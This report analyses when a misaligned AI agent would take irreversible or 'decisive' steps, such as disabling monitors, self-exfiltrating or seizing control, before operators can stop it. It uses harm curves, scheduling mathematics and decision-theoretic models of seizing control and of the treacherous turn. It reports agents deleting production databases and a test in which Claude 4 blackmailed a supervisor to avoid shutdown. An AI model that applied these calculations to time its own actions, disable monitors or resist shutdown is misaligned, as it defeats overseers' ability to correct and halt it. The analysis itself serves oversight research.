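# Misaligned AI Agents That Take Irreversible Steps Before They Can Be Stopped

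## What a late stop is expected to save

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. Today's agents are usually built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, define an agent as a system that takes in information from its environment, reasons over it with some autonomy, and acts toward goals a user has set. Agents act through tools, which Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, says include code, file systems, web browsers and outside services. Perez notes that a system with such access takes actions that an ordinary chatbot could only describe.

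People who run agents need a way to halt them when something goes wrong, but the halt often comes after harm has begun. The usual defence of such a late stop is that it still prevents the rest of the harm. However, an agent that expects to be stopped may be able to arrange its actions so that little harm is left to prevent. This became a practical question in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

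### Erring agents, hostile agents and the time they have

A misaligned agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue goals its operators do not share. Here, a hostile agent means a misaligned agent that plans around the people who might stop it, whether or not it has malice or feelings. An agent that only makes mistakes may do just as much damage, but the possibility of being stopped does not affect what it does or when.

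Perez makes much the same distinction by comparing agents with older machines. A train resists stopping only through its momentum, whereas a sufficiently capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it. He also cautions against treating this as the normal case. He cites a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios in which resisting shutdown had one of the lowest misalignment rates of the motives tested, at about 16%. The more common failure was drift, in which an agent takes one sensible-looking step after another until it does something unacceptable.

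Two delays determine how long either kind of agent can go on. The detection lag is the time from a harmful action to someone noticing it, and the halting lag is the time from noticing to the agent stopping. Separating them is useful because detection and halting fail for different reasons. In one incident that Wang and colleagues describe, someone noticed an agent deleting the contents of a Gmail inbox in bulk, but repeated stop commands did not halt it. When nobody knows the lags in advance, the useful quantity is the stopping rate, the chance per unit of time that someone detects and halts the agent.

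Engineers have begun to measure these delays inside agent systems. *AIR* (2026), a paper on incident response for agents, separates the time a system takes to detect an incident from the time it takes to contain and repair the damage. The second figure is broader than the halting lag because it includes repair. Detection took a small fraction of the agent's running time, while the response typically took about as long as the agent's own work. The paper contrasts this with conventional security metrics, which cover whole breaches and often run to days or months. An agent whose detection depends on the conventional process therefore has a lot of time to act.

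Some harms also remain after the agent is stopped. Here, an action counts as irreversible if undoing it would cost too much or take too long to spare the people affected, even if undoing it is logically possible. Perez gives the example of an agent that sells off an investment portfolio, after which reversing the trades is slow, costly and incomplete. Wang and colleagues record a case in which Google's Antigravity agent erased an entire drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files, and attempts to recover the data largely failed.

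A decisive step is an irreversible action that also removes or weakens the operators' later means of correction, which makes further losses harder to prevent. Disabling a monitor could be one. Another is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) somewhere its developer does not control.

### The case for stopping late

Stopping a misaligned agent late still limits the damage in a large class of failures, because harm usually takes time to accumulate. Whoever orders the halt needs only to see that the harm is continuing, not to know why the agent is misbehaving or to have foreseen that it would. Averting a given amount of harm after the first damage is worth as much as preventing the same amount beforehand.

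The realistic alternative to a late stop is often no stop at all. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 reports of harm from the AI Incident Database, a public collection, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained. Compared with that record, a halt an hour late is an improvement. Drift strengthens the case for a late stop because it tends to leave traces before the worst happens. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps before they occurred.

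The case for a late stop depends on a large part of the harm still lying ahead when the stop takes effect, though people who make the case seldom say so. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, encountered this problem while writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Their fictional robotics company lets an AI agent write product code and promises to take the agent down once anyone confirms that it is scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims. That promise, they write, "seems strong, until the temporal dimension is considered". Between detection and take-down, the code can move into a build and on to a test cell or a product. For products that have already shipped, they conclude that take-down is necessary but not sufficient, because suspending the agent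 does nothing about code it has already written.

### The harm curve

The premise can be stated exactly. Let h(t) be the rate at which an agent does harm at time t, counted from the start of the harmful activity. The harm curve H(T) is the total harm done if the agent is stopped at time T, that is, the sum of the harm rate up to that moment:

H(T) = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt

A sudden harm shows up as a vertical jump in the curve. Let L be the time at which the activity would have ended with nobody intervening. The share of the harm that a stop at T averts is then

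1 − H(T)/H(L).

Harm belongs on the curve at the moment when halting the agent can no longer prevent it, which may be well before anyone suffers. Perez imagines a misaligned agent that diverts electricity to its own computation and so shuts down the plants that desalinate most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, and their capacity returns only over days. The harm from the shortage therefore goes on the curve at the time the plants failed, except for any part that halting the agent after that point could still have prevented. Similarly, a successful self-exfiltration makes the curve jump when the copy is complete, by the amount of harm the copy goes on to do.

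This example uses numbers invented for this report. An agent would do 100 units of harm over 100 minutes if left alone. In the even case, it does one unit per minute. In the sudden case, it does 90 units at minute 2 and the other 10 evenly over the remaining 98 minutes.

| Agent stopped at | Averted, even harm | Averted, sudden harm |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 1 | 99% | 100% |
| Minute 10 | 90% | about 9% |
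| Minute 20 | 80% | about 8% |
| Minute 50 | 50% | about 5% |

A stop at minute 20 averts four-fifths of the harm when harm is even and about a twelfth when it is sudden, although the total harm and the duration are the same. Moving the stop from minute 20 to minute 10 averts another 10 percentage points of the harm in the even case but only about one point in the sudden case. In the sudden case, reacting faster helps very little until the stop comes before minute 2, when it averts another 90 points. An operator who halves the response time may therefore gain a good deal of safety or almost none.

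The shape of the curve can also make a late stop more effective. If the 90 units occur at minute 60 and the other 10 are spread evenly over the whole period, a stop at minute 20 averts 98% of the harm.

Suppose the 90 units of sudden harm come at a random minute, with every minute equally likely, while the other 10 units accumulate evenly from the start and reveal the problem. A stop at minute 20 then comes before the sudden harm four times in five and averts 80% of the total harm on average, the same as when all the harm accumulates evenly. So a late stop can still limit the damage when harm is sudden, provided that the timing of the harm is unrelated to the timing of the stop and that something reveals the problem earlier. The calculation changes when a hostile agent can choose the minute.

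### Two cases without a hostile agent

The 2012 trading failure at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, was close to the even curve, though its automated order router was conventional software, not an AI agent. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers before trading on August 1, 2012. Old code on that server kept sending orders to the market without taking account of how many shares Knight had already traded. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth billions of dollars and ultimately lost over $460 million.

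That is roughly $10 million for each minute the router ran. If the loss had built up at a constant rate, a stop at minute 15 would have spared Knight about $300 million. The SEC does not break the loss down by minute, and it may well have grown faster toward the end, because in one attempted fix staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which set off the old code there too. In that case, the earlier stop would have saved more.

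Nearly all of the delay at Knight was halting lag. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 automated e-mails pointing to the fault, but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. At the open, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up, but they had no automatic cut-off, no quick way to trace the source, and no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The damage-limitation argument fits this kind of failure well, because a halt at almost any point in those 45 minutes would have saved a lot of money.

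A coding agent can finish doing damage before anyone knows to stop it. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a company founder's production database, the live data the business runs on, despite an explicit freeze on changes. Wang and colleagues note that the founder learned of the deletion after it was complete.

In April 2026, PocketOS, a small firm whose software car-rental companies use to run their bookings, was using a Cursor coding agent that ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the firm's founder, Jer Crane, the agent deleted the production database and all the backups stored with it in a single call to the firm's infrastructure provider, Railway. "It took 9 seconds," he wrote. Wang and colleagues use the incident as their high-autonomy example of "no timely intervention", a failure in which people have no meaningful opportunity to stop an action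 before it takes effect.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent was trying to act before it could be stopped. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that it was trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials, and warns that some details come from the chatbot's own explanation, which may be unreliable. When a fast system has broad permissions, an ordinary mistake can do nearly all of its harm before anyone can react, so a sudden jump in the harm curve is poor evidence of hostility.

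The news aggregator Particle.news, in *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*, reports that the firm first had to fall back on a three-month-old backup, and that Railway later restored the lost data from off-site disaster backups. The deletion falls short of a decisive step because it removed the nearest means of correction but not the last one. Halting the agent at second ten would not have recovered any data it had already deleted. The off-site backups limited the damage because the deletion had not reached them.

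### The objection in four premises

The objection to late stops concerns an agent that acts as fast as the one in the PocketOS deletion and also takes the stop into account, which the PocketOS agent did not do.

1. The agent foresees that someone will probably stop it once its harmful activity comes to light.
2. The agent can choose the order of its actions.
3. At least one decisive step fits inside the two lags: the agent can complete it before detection and halting have run their course.
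4. The agent prefers to take that step first.

If all four hold, the agent has already completed the decisive step when the stop arrives. It has front-loaded its harm, meaning it has taken the decisive steps before a stop is likely. An agent could do honest work for months and still front-load, if it takes the decisive step at the start of the harmful activity, before anyone has a reason to intervene. Time zero on the harm curve is therefore the start of the harmful activity, not of the deployment.

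Each premise can fail separately. The first fails if the agent has no model of its overseers or wrongly believes nobody is watching. The second fails when one action depends on another, because an agent cannot use access it has not yet obtained, and the steps needed to obtain it may expose the agent. The third fails if the step takes longer than detecting and halting the agent. A nine-second deletion can finish before any process that involves a human stops it, but a three-hour step cannot finish if detection and halting together take ten minutes. The third also fails if the operators can easily undo the step, because the step is then not decisive. The fourth may fail because an agent might serve its own goals better by waiting for wider access, or by never taking a step that would expose it.

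The case of the erased database met only the part of the third premise about speed, and that was enough to make a stop useless. The other premises matter because they would make such failures systematic rather than a matter of bad luck. An agent acting in error may take its worst action before or after the stop, but an agent that satisfies all four premises will take it before the stop whenever it can.

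Even then, the premises establish only that the decisive step comes before the stop. How much harm the stop averts depends on how much of the total that step accounts for, which was 90 units out of 100 in the worked example. If the step at minute 2 accounted for 30 units instead, with the other 70 spread evenly over the remaining time, the same stop at minute 20 would still avert about 57% of the harm.

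## The order in which an agent that expects to be stopped would act

The fourth premise, that a hostile agent would rather take its decisive step first, can be partly tested with mathematics. An agent faces a scheduling problem when it has several things to do and doesn't know how much time it has. Operations research, the mathematical study of how to plan work, has dealt with such problems since the 1950s. Its results support the premise when the decisive step is quick and hard to notice, but the agent may do better by putting off a step that is slow or conspicuous.

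The scheduling papers are about machines, jobs and searches. This report's author applies their rules to a hostile agent, and the numbers in the examples are also the author's own unless a source is named. The value of a step is how much it advances the agent's own goals. This can differ from the harm to the operators, but the examples treat the two as equal until the difference matters.

### Rules for work that may be cut short

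W. E. Smith published the oldest of these rules in 1956. It applies when several jobs are waiting for one machine and each has a weight that measures how bad it is to keep that job waiting. As Agnetis and Lidbetter explain in *The Largest-Z-ratio-First algorithm is 0.8531-approximate for scheduling unreliable jobs* (2019), the rule is to divide each job's weight by the time it takes and run the jobs from the highest ratio to the lowest. A job with weight 8 that takes 2 minutes goes ahead of one with weight 30 that takes 10 minutes, because its ratio is 4 and the other's is 3. *Elements of Scheduling* (Lawler, Queyranne and colleagues, 2020) has a chapter on the rule and covers its extension to other goals and to jobs that have to wait for other jobs.

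Smith's rule assumes that the machine will finish every job. *Scheduling Independent Tasks on Parallel Processors* (Rothkopf, 1966) gives the best order for a single processor when later costs are discounted at a constant rate. A constant risk of interruption has the same effect as this discounting. If an agent faces the same chance of being halted in every minute, value an hour away is worth less to it than value now. *Minimization of Time-Varying Costs in Single-Machine Scheduling* presents a more general rule that covers both Smith's case and discounted costs.

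Other researchers assumed that the risk of being stopped comes from the jobs themselves. In the quiz show that gives Kadane's *Quiz Show Problems* (1968) its title, a contestant chooses the order of the questions, collects a prize for each right answer and goes home at the first wrong one. The hardest question may carry the largest prize, but a contestant who starts with it may go home with nothing.

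Agnetis, Leus and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreliable Job Selection and Sequencing Problem*, set out the industrial version. A machine works through a list of jobs and may break down for good during any of them, in which case it loses that job and all the later ones. A job succeeds with probability π and then pays a reward R. The best order runs from the highest value of

πR / (1 − π)

to the lowest, a result the paper credits to Mitten in 1960 and Kadane in 1969. The top of the fraction is what the job brings in on average, and the bottom is the chance that it ends the run. For example, a job with a reward of 10 and a 90% chance of success scores 90. A job with a reward of 50 and an even chance scores only 50, so it goes second although it brings in more on average. Running the safer job first yields 31.5 in total, against 29.5 for the opposite order.

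Some of this work concerns machines that run unattended. In *Sequencing unreliable jobs on parallel machines* (Agnetis, Detti and colleagues, 2009), a failed job blocks the jobs queued behind it until the unsupervised period ends. A hostile agent, by contrast, loses its remaining steps because a supervisor is present.

### When a stop can come at any moment

Suppose someone may stop the agent at any time, at a constant rate r that doesn't depend on what the agent is doing. The chance that it is still running at time t is then e^(−rt). Each step takes time d and has value v, which the agent keeps once the step is complete, even if it is stopped later. An unfinished step is worth nothing.

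To find the best order, take two neighbouring steps, A and B, and check whether swapping them helps. The swap makes no difference to any other step, because A and B together take the same time in either order. Measured from the moment the pair begins, the expected values are

A then B: v_A·e^(−r·d_A) + v_B·e^(−r(d_A + d_B))

B then A: v_B·e^(−r·d_B) + v_A·e^(−r(d_A + d_B)).

Subtracting the second line from the first and collecting the terms for each step shows that A should go first when

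v_A·e^(−r·d_A) / (1 − e^(−r·d_A)) > v_B·e^(−r·d_B) / (1 − e^(−r·d_B)).

Each side depends on one step only, so every step has a score of its own:

v·e^(−rd) / (1 − e^(−rd)).

Whenever a lower-scoring step comes just before a higher-scoring one, the agent gains by swapping them, so the best plan runs from the highest score to the lowest. This is the same rule as for unreliable jobs, with e^(−rd) as the chance that a step finishes before the stop. When r is very small, the score is close to v/(rd). Since r is the same for every step, the agent then follows Smith's rule and orders steps by value per unit of time.

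Under this rule, the agent takes the decisive step early when that step is worth a lot for the time it takes. The agent in the earlier example would do 100 units of harm in 100 minutes, 90 of them in one sudden step. Suppose that step takes 2 minutes and the other 10 units build up evenly over the remaining 98. The stopping rate is 0.05 a minute, so the stop comes after 20 minutes on average.

If the agent takes the big step at a random point in its plan, the stop averts about 82% of the harm on average. That falls to about 17% if the agent follows the rule and takes the step first, and rises to 97% if it takes the step last. The operators react equally fast in all three cases, and only the order differs.

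However, a high stopping rate favours quick steps, and the decisive step may be slow. Suppose the decisive step is worth 100 to the agent and takes 20 minutes, while a minor step is worth 8 and takes 2 minutes. The table gives the agent's expected value for each order.

| Stopping rate | Decisive step first | Minor step first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 a minute | 97.7 | 97.5 |
| 0.05 a minute | 39.5 | 40.5 |

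The decisive step has the higher value per minute, so the agent does best to take it first when a stop is unlikely. The best order changes when the rate of stops reaches about 0.024 a minute, which gives the agent an average of about 42 minutes before it is stopped. Above that rate, the agent does better to secure the small gain before it starts a step it may not finish. An agent under closer watch may therefore put its decisive step later in the plan, which is the opposite of what the objection to late stops suggests.

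These results depend on the agent not knowing when the stop will come. An agent that knew it had exactly 30 minutes would only need to choose steps that fit into that time. It could take them in any order, even leaving the decisive step until last.

### When the steps themselves raise the alarm

In many cases nobody has a reason to stop the agent until it does something noticeable. Suppose that each step escapes notice with probability q. If someone does notice a step, they halt the agent before the next one, but the agent keeps the value of the step it has just completed. Time no longer matters. Taking A and then B is worth v_A + q_A·v_B, and the reverse order is worth v_B + q_B·v_A. A should go first when

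v_A / (1 − q_A) > v_B / (1 − q_B).

A step's score is its value divided by the chance that someone notices it. The value isn't multiplied by q, the chance that the step goes unnoticed, because the agent keeps the value of a step even if someone notices it, whereas a machine that breaks down loses the value of the job it was doing.

Compare a decisive step worth 100 with a quiet step worth 10 that escapes notice 98% of the time.

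| Chance that the decisive step escapes notice | Decisive step first | Quiet step first |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 109 | 108 |
| 80% | 108 | 108 |
| 50% | 105 | 108 |

The agent takes the decisive step first if that step goes unnoticed more than 80% of the time. Below 80%, it finishes the steps that are unlikely to be noticed before taking any conspicuous ones.

This helps the operators less than it may seem to. If the agent has to take one quiet step first, it still reaches the decisive step 98 times in 100. A conspicuous step then provokes a halt just after the worst of the harm. The harm curve stays low for a while, jumps, and ends, which still counts as front-loading.

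Delaying the decisive step protects the operators only if the quiet steps before it give them enough chances to notice something. If each quiet step carries an independent 2% chance of detection, the agent reaches the decisive step undetected about 82% of the time after ten quiet steps and about 36% of the time after fifty. An agent with many slightly risky steps to take may therefore expose itself before the decisive one, assuming it neither skips those steps nor waits for a better moment.

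### Steps that make a stop less likely

Both rules score each step as if taking it left the risk of all the others unchanged. This is wrong for a step that lowers the stopping rate, such as disabling a monitor, because it makes every later step safer for the agent. If such a step is worth nothing in itself, both rules score it zero and wrongly put it last.

Suppose the agent has a plan that takes 60 minutes and is worth 100 if completed. At a stopping rate of 0.05 per minute, the agent has about a 5% chance of finishing, so the plan's expected value is about 5. If the agent first spends 5 minutes on a step that cuts the rate to 0.005, it has a 22% chance of being stopped during those 5 minutes, but the plan's expected value rises to about 58.

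In general, a preparation that takes time s and lowers the rate from r to r′ pays off for a plan of length D when

s < D(1 − r′/r).

In the example, the agent would gain from the preparation even if it took up to 54 minutes. The gain is so large that trying it would be worthwhile even if someone might notice and halt the agent immediately, as long as the preparation went unnoticed more than about 9% of the time.

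Much of this depends on the value arriving only at the end of the hour. If the value builds up evenly, the plan is worth about 32 without the preparation and 67 with it, so the preparation is worthwhile only if it escapes notice at least 47% of the time. Disabling a monitor is still attractive to the agent, but a good chance of detection is now enough to deter it.

This is why disabling monitors comes first in the argument against late stops. It is also a decisive step if the operators cannot quickly restore the monitor. But this preparation is a waste of time for a plan that takes five minutes, let alone for a deletion that takes nine seconds.

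Suppose an agent with the 60-minute plan can also take a quick step that is worth 50 and takes 1 minute. Taking the quick step first, then lowering the stopping rate, then carrying out the long plan is worth about 102, compared with about 96 if the agent lowers the rate before doing anything else. Only tests can show how often current models disable monitors at all.

Another kind of preparation makes later harm harder to undo without changing the stopping rate. In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key. Attackers who destroy the backups first gain nothing from that step alone, but the victim then cannot restore any files encrypted afterward, even after cutting the attack short.

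### What breaks the rules

The scores, like the second premise, assume that the agent can take steps in any order. Kadane and Simon (1975), in *Optimal Detection Search*, prove a rule for cases where some steps have to come before others. Their searcher is looking for a hidden object, may have to search some places before others, and wants to keep the expected cost low. Their proof also swaps neighbours, but it can move whole blocs of steps. Of the blocs that can come first, the searcher chooses the one with the best overall ratio, completes it without other steps in between, and repeats this with what is left.

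The same reasoning applies to an agent that collects value until someone notices it. Suppose the decisive step is worth 100 and escapes notice 90% of the time. On its own, it scores 1,000, so the agent takes it before the quiet step, which is worth 10 and scores 500. Now suppose the agent must first gain access, which is worth nothing and also escapes notice 90% of the time. Access and the decisive step together score only about 474, so the agent takes the quiet step first, which raises its expected total slightly, from 98.1 to 98.2.

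Some plans gain the agent nothing until every step is complete. If the risk of being stopped is constant over time, the order of the steps in such a plan doesn't matter, because the agent has to keep running for the same total time regardless. If the steps themselves raise the alarm, the agent should leave the most conspicuous one until last, because a halt after that step comes too late to stop the plan.

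An agent can also misjudge the stopping rate. In the example with the 20-minute decisive step, an agent that believes the rate is 0.005 when it is really 0.05 chooses the wrong order, but loses only about 1 unit out of 40. It can lose much more through a mistake about preparation. If it underestimates the risk so badly that it does not try to lower the rate, its 60-minute plan is worth 5 instead of 58. Operators should therefore expect little benefit from an agent's confusion about the order of its steps, but they may benefit a lot if it does not know that they are watching.

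Planning becomes harder when every step has a cost. Agnetis and colleagues (2025) consider jobs that must be paid for once they are selected, even if the machine never reaches them. Ordering the selected jobs is as easy as before, but selecting them is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. In one example with three jobs, adding whichever job brings the largest immediate gain yields a profit of 0.103, compared with 0.113 for the best selection.

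This difficulty offers little protection. A hostile agent may have only a handful of steps to consider, and the paper's exact methods solve large cases efficiently. The agent also doesn't need the best plan. Dividing unreliable jobs among several machines is also NP-hard, yet Agnetis and Lidbetter prove that a simple method based on the scores always achieves at least 85% of the best possible reward. However, the machines in that problem fail one at a time, so several agents working in parallel would resemble them only if the operators stopped each agent separately.

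A more serious limitation is that the agent ranks its steps by their value to itself, which may not match the order of harm to the operators. Perez's imagined agent wanted electricity for its own computation, and the water shortage was a side effect. If such an agent had a dozen equally useful ways to get power, it would have no reason to start with the most damaging one. A late stop averts little only if the steps that give the agent the most for their time and risk also cause most of the harm. This is easier to accept for decisive steps than for other kinds of damage, because staying in operation and out of reach helps an agent with almost any goal.

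### Two brothers and 96 databases

People who know their access is about to end face a similar problem, and one American criminal case documents the timing to the minute. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) charges the brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter over the deletion of government databases at a contractor that served more than 45 federal agencies. The contractor fired both men on February 18, 2025. It disabled Sohaib's account at about 4:50 p.m., and he tried to get into the network five minutes later but failed.

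Muneeb still had access. According to the indictment, at about 4:56 p.m. he blocked other users from connecting to or changing a government database, then deleted it. By 5:52 p.m. he had deleted about 96 databases. In May 2026, a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, among other charges, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* that Muneeb had signed a plea deal but then tried to withdraw it.

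The order of events in the indictment fits the scheduling rules fairly well. Locking out other users achieved nothing by itself, but it took less than a minute and made it harder for anyone to interfere. The deletions followed while the access lasted. After the first databases were gone, Muneeb asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. He copied about 1,805 files from a company laptop later, after 6:20 p.m. He had the laptop with him, so that step did not depend on a network connection his employer could cut.

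The case is weak evidence that Muneeb planned around being stopped, because a man who only wanted revenge would also have started with the databases. The harm was also not all done in the first few minutes. The indictment does not give a time for each deletion, but if Muneeb worked at a steady pace, cutting off his access at 5:10 p.m. would have saved about 72 of the 96 databases. If the deletions took several hours, as the department's announcement of the verdict states, cutting off his access then would have saved even more.

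Both men had worked at the contractor for many months before they were fired, Muneeb since October 2023. According to the indictment, the first deletion came six minutes after they lost their jobs. The scheduling rules can explain why someone would hurry when little time was left, but they don't explain when that person would start.

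## Acting at once, waiting, or not acting

A hostile agent with access like Muneeb Akhter's could start its plan on its first day, after a year of good work, or never. The threat of being stopped affects that choice, but doesn't always make the agent more cautious.

### A choice between two payoffs

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) asks when an AI system would gain by taking control from the people who can switch it off. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches human abilities across most kinds of work, but the calculation applies to any agent that plans ahead.

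The agent earns a reward of 1 for each time step in which it keeps running. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor g, which is just below 1 for a patient agent. While the agent stays compliant, humans shut it down with probability p at each step, and after that it earns nothing. The agent can also take a decisive step by seizing control, for example by disabling its off-switch. This reduces its reward once by an amount C, and afterward nobody can stop it.

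An agent that stays compliant for as long as it runs can expect a total of

1 / (1 − g(1 − p)).

An agent that seizes control at once forgoes the current step's reward, pays C, and then collects its reward forever:

−C + g / (1 − g).

With g = 0.99 and p = 0.01, compliance is worth 50.25 and seizing control is worth 99 − C. The agent therefore gains by seizing control if C is less than 48.75, which means it would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to escape a 1% risk per step.

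Whether an agent seizes control depends heavily on its patience, g. Saklakov calculates that an agent with g = 0.9 and a 10% risk of being stopped at each step would accept a loss of at most about 3.74 to seize control. An agent with g = 0.5 would not seize control even if it lost nothing by doing so and the risk of being stopped were 50%, because it gives too little weight to the future.

In this model, the agent either seizes control immediately or never does. To see why, call the value of permanent compliance V and the value of seizing control now W. An agent that plans to comply for n steps and then seize control can expect

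(1 − qⁿ)·V + qⁿ·W, where q = g(1 − p).

This is a weighted average of V and W, and each step of delay moves some of the weight from W to V. The agent therefore loses value with every delay if W is larger, and should put off the seizure forever if V is larger. With C = 0 and the other numbers as before, seizing control is worth 99 now but only about 90 if the agent plans to do it ten steps later.

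The result depends on nothing changing while the agent waits. Saklakov also assumes that every attempt succeeds, and he notes that the analysis would be more complex if waiting made success more likely or reduced the resources it required.

He also claims that almost every misaligned agent would have an incentive to seize control at some point. He relies on a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues, which shows that, in a broad class of environments, the best plan for most possible reward functions avoids shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that knowing what happens under most variations of an agent's values reveals little about how that agent will behave. Training doesn't pick goals at random from all possible goals. This objection doesn't affect the two formulas, which describe what an agent would do if it valued its own continued operation in this way but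 don't estimate how many agents do.

### Waiting for better odds

Suppose instead that an attempt succeeds with probability s, and that a failed attempt ends with the agent shut down and earning nothing. Saklakov does not work out this case, but his numbers extend to it. If C = 0, an attempt is worth 99s, which beats compliance only when s is above about 0.51. An agent with worse odds does better to keep working, at least for now.

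The agent's odds of success may improve if it waits. Suppose an attempt now would succeed 90% of the time and is worth 89.1. If the agent waits one step, it earns 1, has a 99% chance of surviving, and can then try at the new odds if it survives. Waiting is worth more if those odds are above about 91%, so an improvement of less than one percentage point is enough to justify the delay.

When the agent's chance of success rises steadily, the faster it rises, the higher it must be before the agent acts. If it rises by a quarter of a percentage point per step, the agent acts once it reaches about 63%. If it rises by half a point, the agent waits for about 75%, and if it rises by a full point, the agent waits until success is practically certain. Above 99%, the agent has no reason to wait, because even guaranteed success at the next step would not make up for the delay.

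*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a pattern Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. A weak AI cooperates, and does so better as it gets smarter, but strikes without warning once it is strong enough. In his story, developers conclude from years of experience that smarter systems are safer. They test a new system in a sealed environment, see only good behavior, and release it.

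Bostrom warns that a treacherous turn can also come from an agent that honestly tries to please its sponsor until it becomes capable enough to discover a more effective method that the sponsor would hate. The Alignment Forum's page *Treacherous Turn* adds that a weak agent may cooperate because trade is the best way to get what it wants, until it can get more by other means. In both cases, the early good behavior is real but is weak evidence of how the agent will act later.

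A safe agent and a hostile agent that is waiting would behave alike, so good behavior is weak evidence either way. This is a problem for the operators and also for the treacherous turn hypothesis, because someone who believes it will find it hard to name any behavior that would change their mind. The hypothesis also requires the agent to hide its aims through a long period when it is clever enough to have a plan but not yet able to carry it out. Agents of middling ability make mistakes, and some may act too early and reveal themselves.

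This account also fits today's systems imperfectly because a deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, so waiting does not make the model smarter. Its odds of success can still improve if operators give it wider access or watch it less closely, but the gains in ability go mostly to the next model.

### What makes waiting expensive

A hostile agent has a reason to act quickly if it expects a newer model to replace it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that companies routinely replace software, and that a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. An owner therefore gains more from replacing an agent that is more misaligned.

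A known replacement date can matter as much as a large increase in the risk of being stopped. In Saklakov's example, compliance was worth 50.25, but it is worth only about 16.6 if the agent knows that its operators will retire it after 20 steps. The agent would then accept a 17% chance of success instead of requiring 51%. If its chance of success stays at 50%, however, it does best to collect its reward until just before the date and then make its attempt.

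In one test, an AI model acted before a scheduled shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts how Lynch and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to fictional e-mails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Blackmail is not a decisive step. The researchers had also set up both the threat of shutdown and the means of resisting it, so the test doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

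Retraining has a similar effect to replacement. The system keeps running, but it may no longer pursue its earlier goals, which would hinder those goals as much as switching the system off. The agent may also get no warning, because developers can change a model without telling it.

Competition among AI systems can also shorten the wait. Saklakov suggests that if two misaligned systems exist, one might confront humans first to gain an advantage over the other. Even without a race, an agent's chance of success may fall as rivals take the resources it needs or as defenders improve their monitoring. An agent with a 60% chance today and a 40% chance next month has to act now or give up the attempt.

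These pressures are weaker if the agent expects its successor to share its goals. Bostrom notes that such an agent might be indifferent to its own termination. It might even malfunction on purpose in some reassuring way, so that engineers believe they have learned something and trust the next system more. Halting the agent prevents whatever that system would have done, but the next one may have the same goal.

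The timing of a hostile agent's move depends far more on what it expects to gain or lose by waiting than on how long it has been deployed. Harm is front-loaded if the decisive step comes before anyone can stop the agent, and this can be true even of an agent that waits a year for better access. A trial period at the start of a deployment catches only agents that move early, and a long clean record doesn't make a later jump in harm any smaller.

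### Whether a threatened stop deters or provokes

Raising the chance of a stop makes compliance less valuable to the agent, which can provoke the attempt that the stop was meant to prevent. The table below shows the values that Saklakov's formulas give with g = 0.99 and C = 0. The last column adds the possibility of failure.

| Chance of a stop per step | Value of staying compliant | Odds of success above which an attempt pays |
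|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | none, even if success is certain |
| 1% | 50 | 51% |
| 5% | 17 | 17% |

The agent gives up only one step's reward by seizing control if nobody will ever stop it. With a 5% risk of being stopped at every step, it will try to seize control even if its chance of success is only about one in six.

In this table, the chance of a stop is the chance that humans shut down an agent that is still complying. An off-switch that works against an agent that has already begun to seize control instead lowers the agent's odds of success. Suppose a better switch cuts those odds from 60% to 40%. If compliant agents face a 1% risk of being shut down, the better switch deters the agent, because the value of an attempt falls from about 59 to 40, below the 50 it gets by complying. If the risk is 5%, the switch doesn't deter the agent, because an attempt is still worth 40 and complying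 is worth only 17.

A threat therefore deters best when good behavior protects the agent from it. Salib and Goldstein argue similarly that further legal penalties give an AI system little reason to behave if it already expects humans to turn it off, because it can't be threatened with anything worse. In the model, too, a failed attempt leaves the agent with nothing, as an ordinary shutdown does, so the agent risks only the value of complying.

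Operators can't always offer that protection. An agent may look compliant while evidence of its real aims accumulates, and people who discover those aims will want to halt it even if it hasn't acted yet. If operators promised to leave such an agent running, they would lose the benefit of finding out in time.

Provoking an agent can also help the operators, because an agent in a hurry acts when its chance of success is lower. The table shows when an agent would act under three conditions if it starts with a 20% chance of success and gains half a percentage point per step. In the last condition, the operators also halve its chance of success at every step.

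| | 1% risk of a stop | 5% risk of a stop | 5% risk, odds halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step at which it moves | 111 | 10 | 44 |
| Odds of success at that step | 75.5% | 25% | 21% |
| Chance that it gets that far | 33% | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of a successful seizure | 25% | 15% | 2% |

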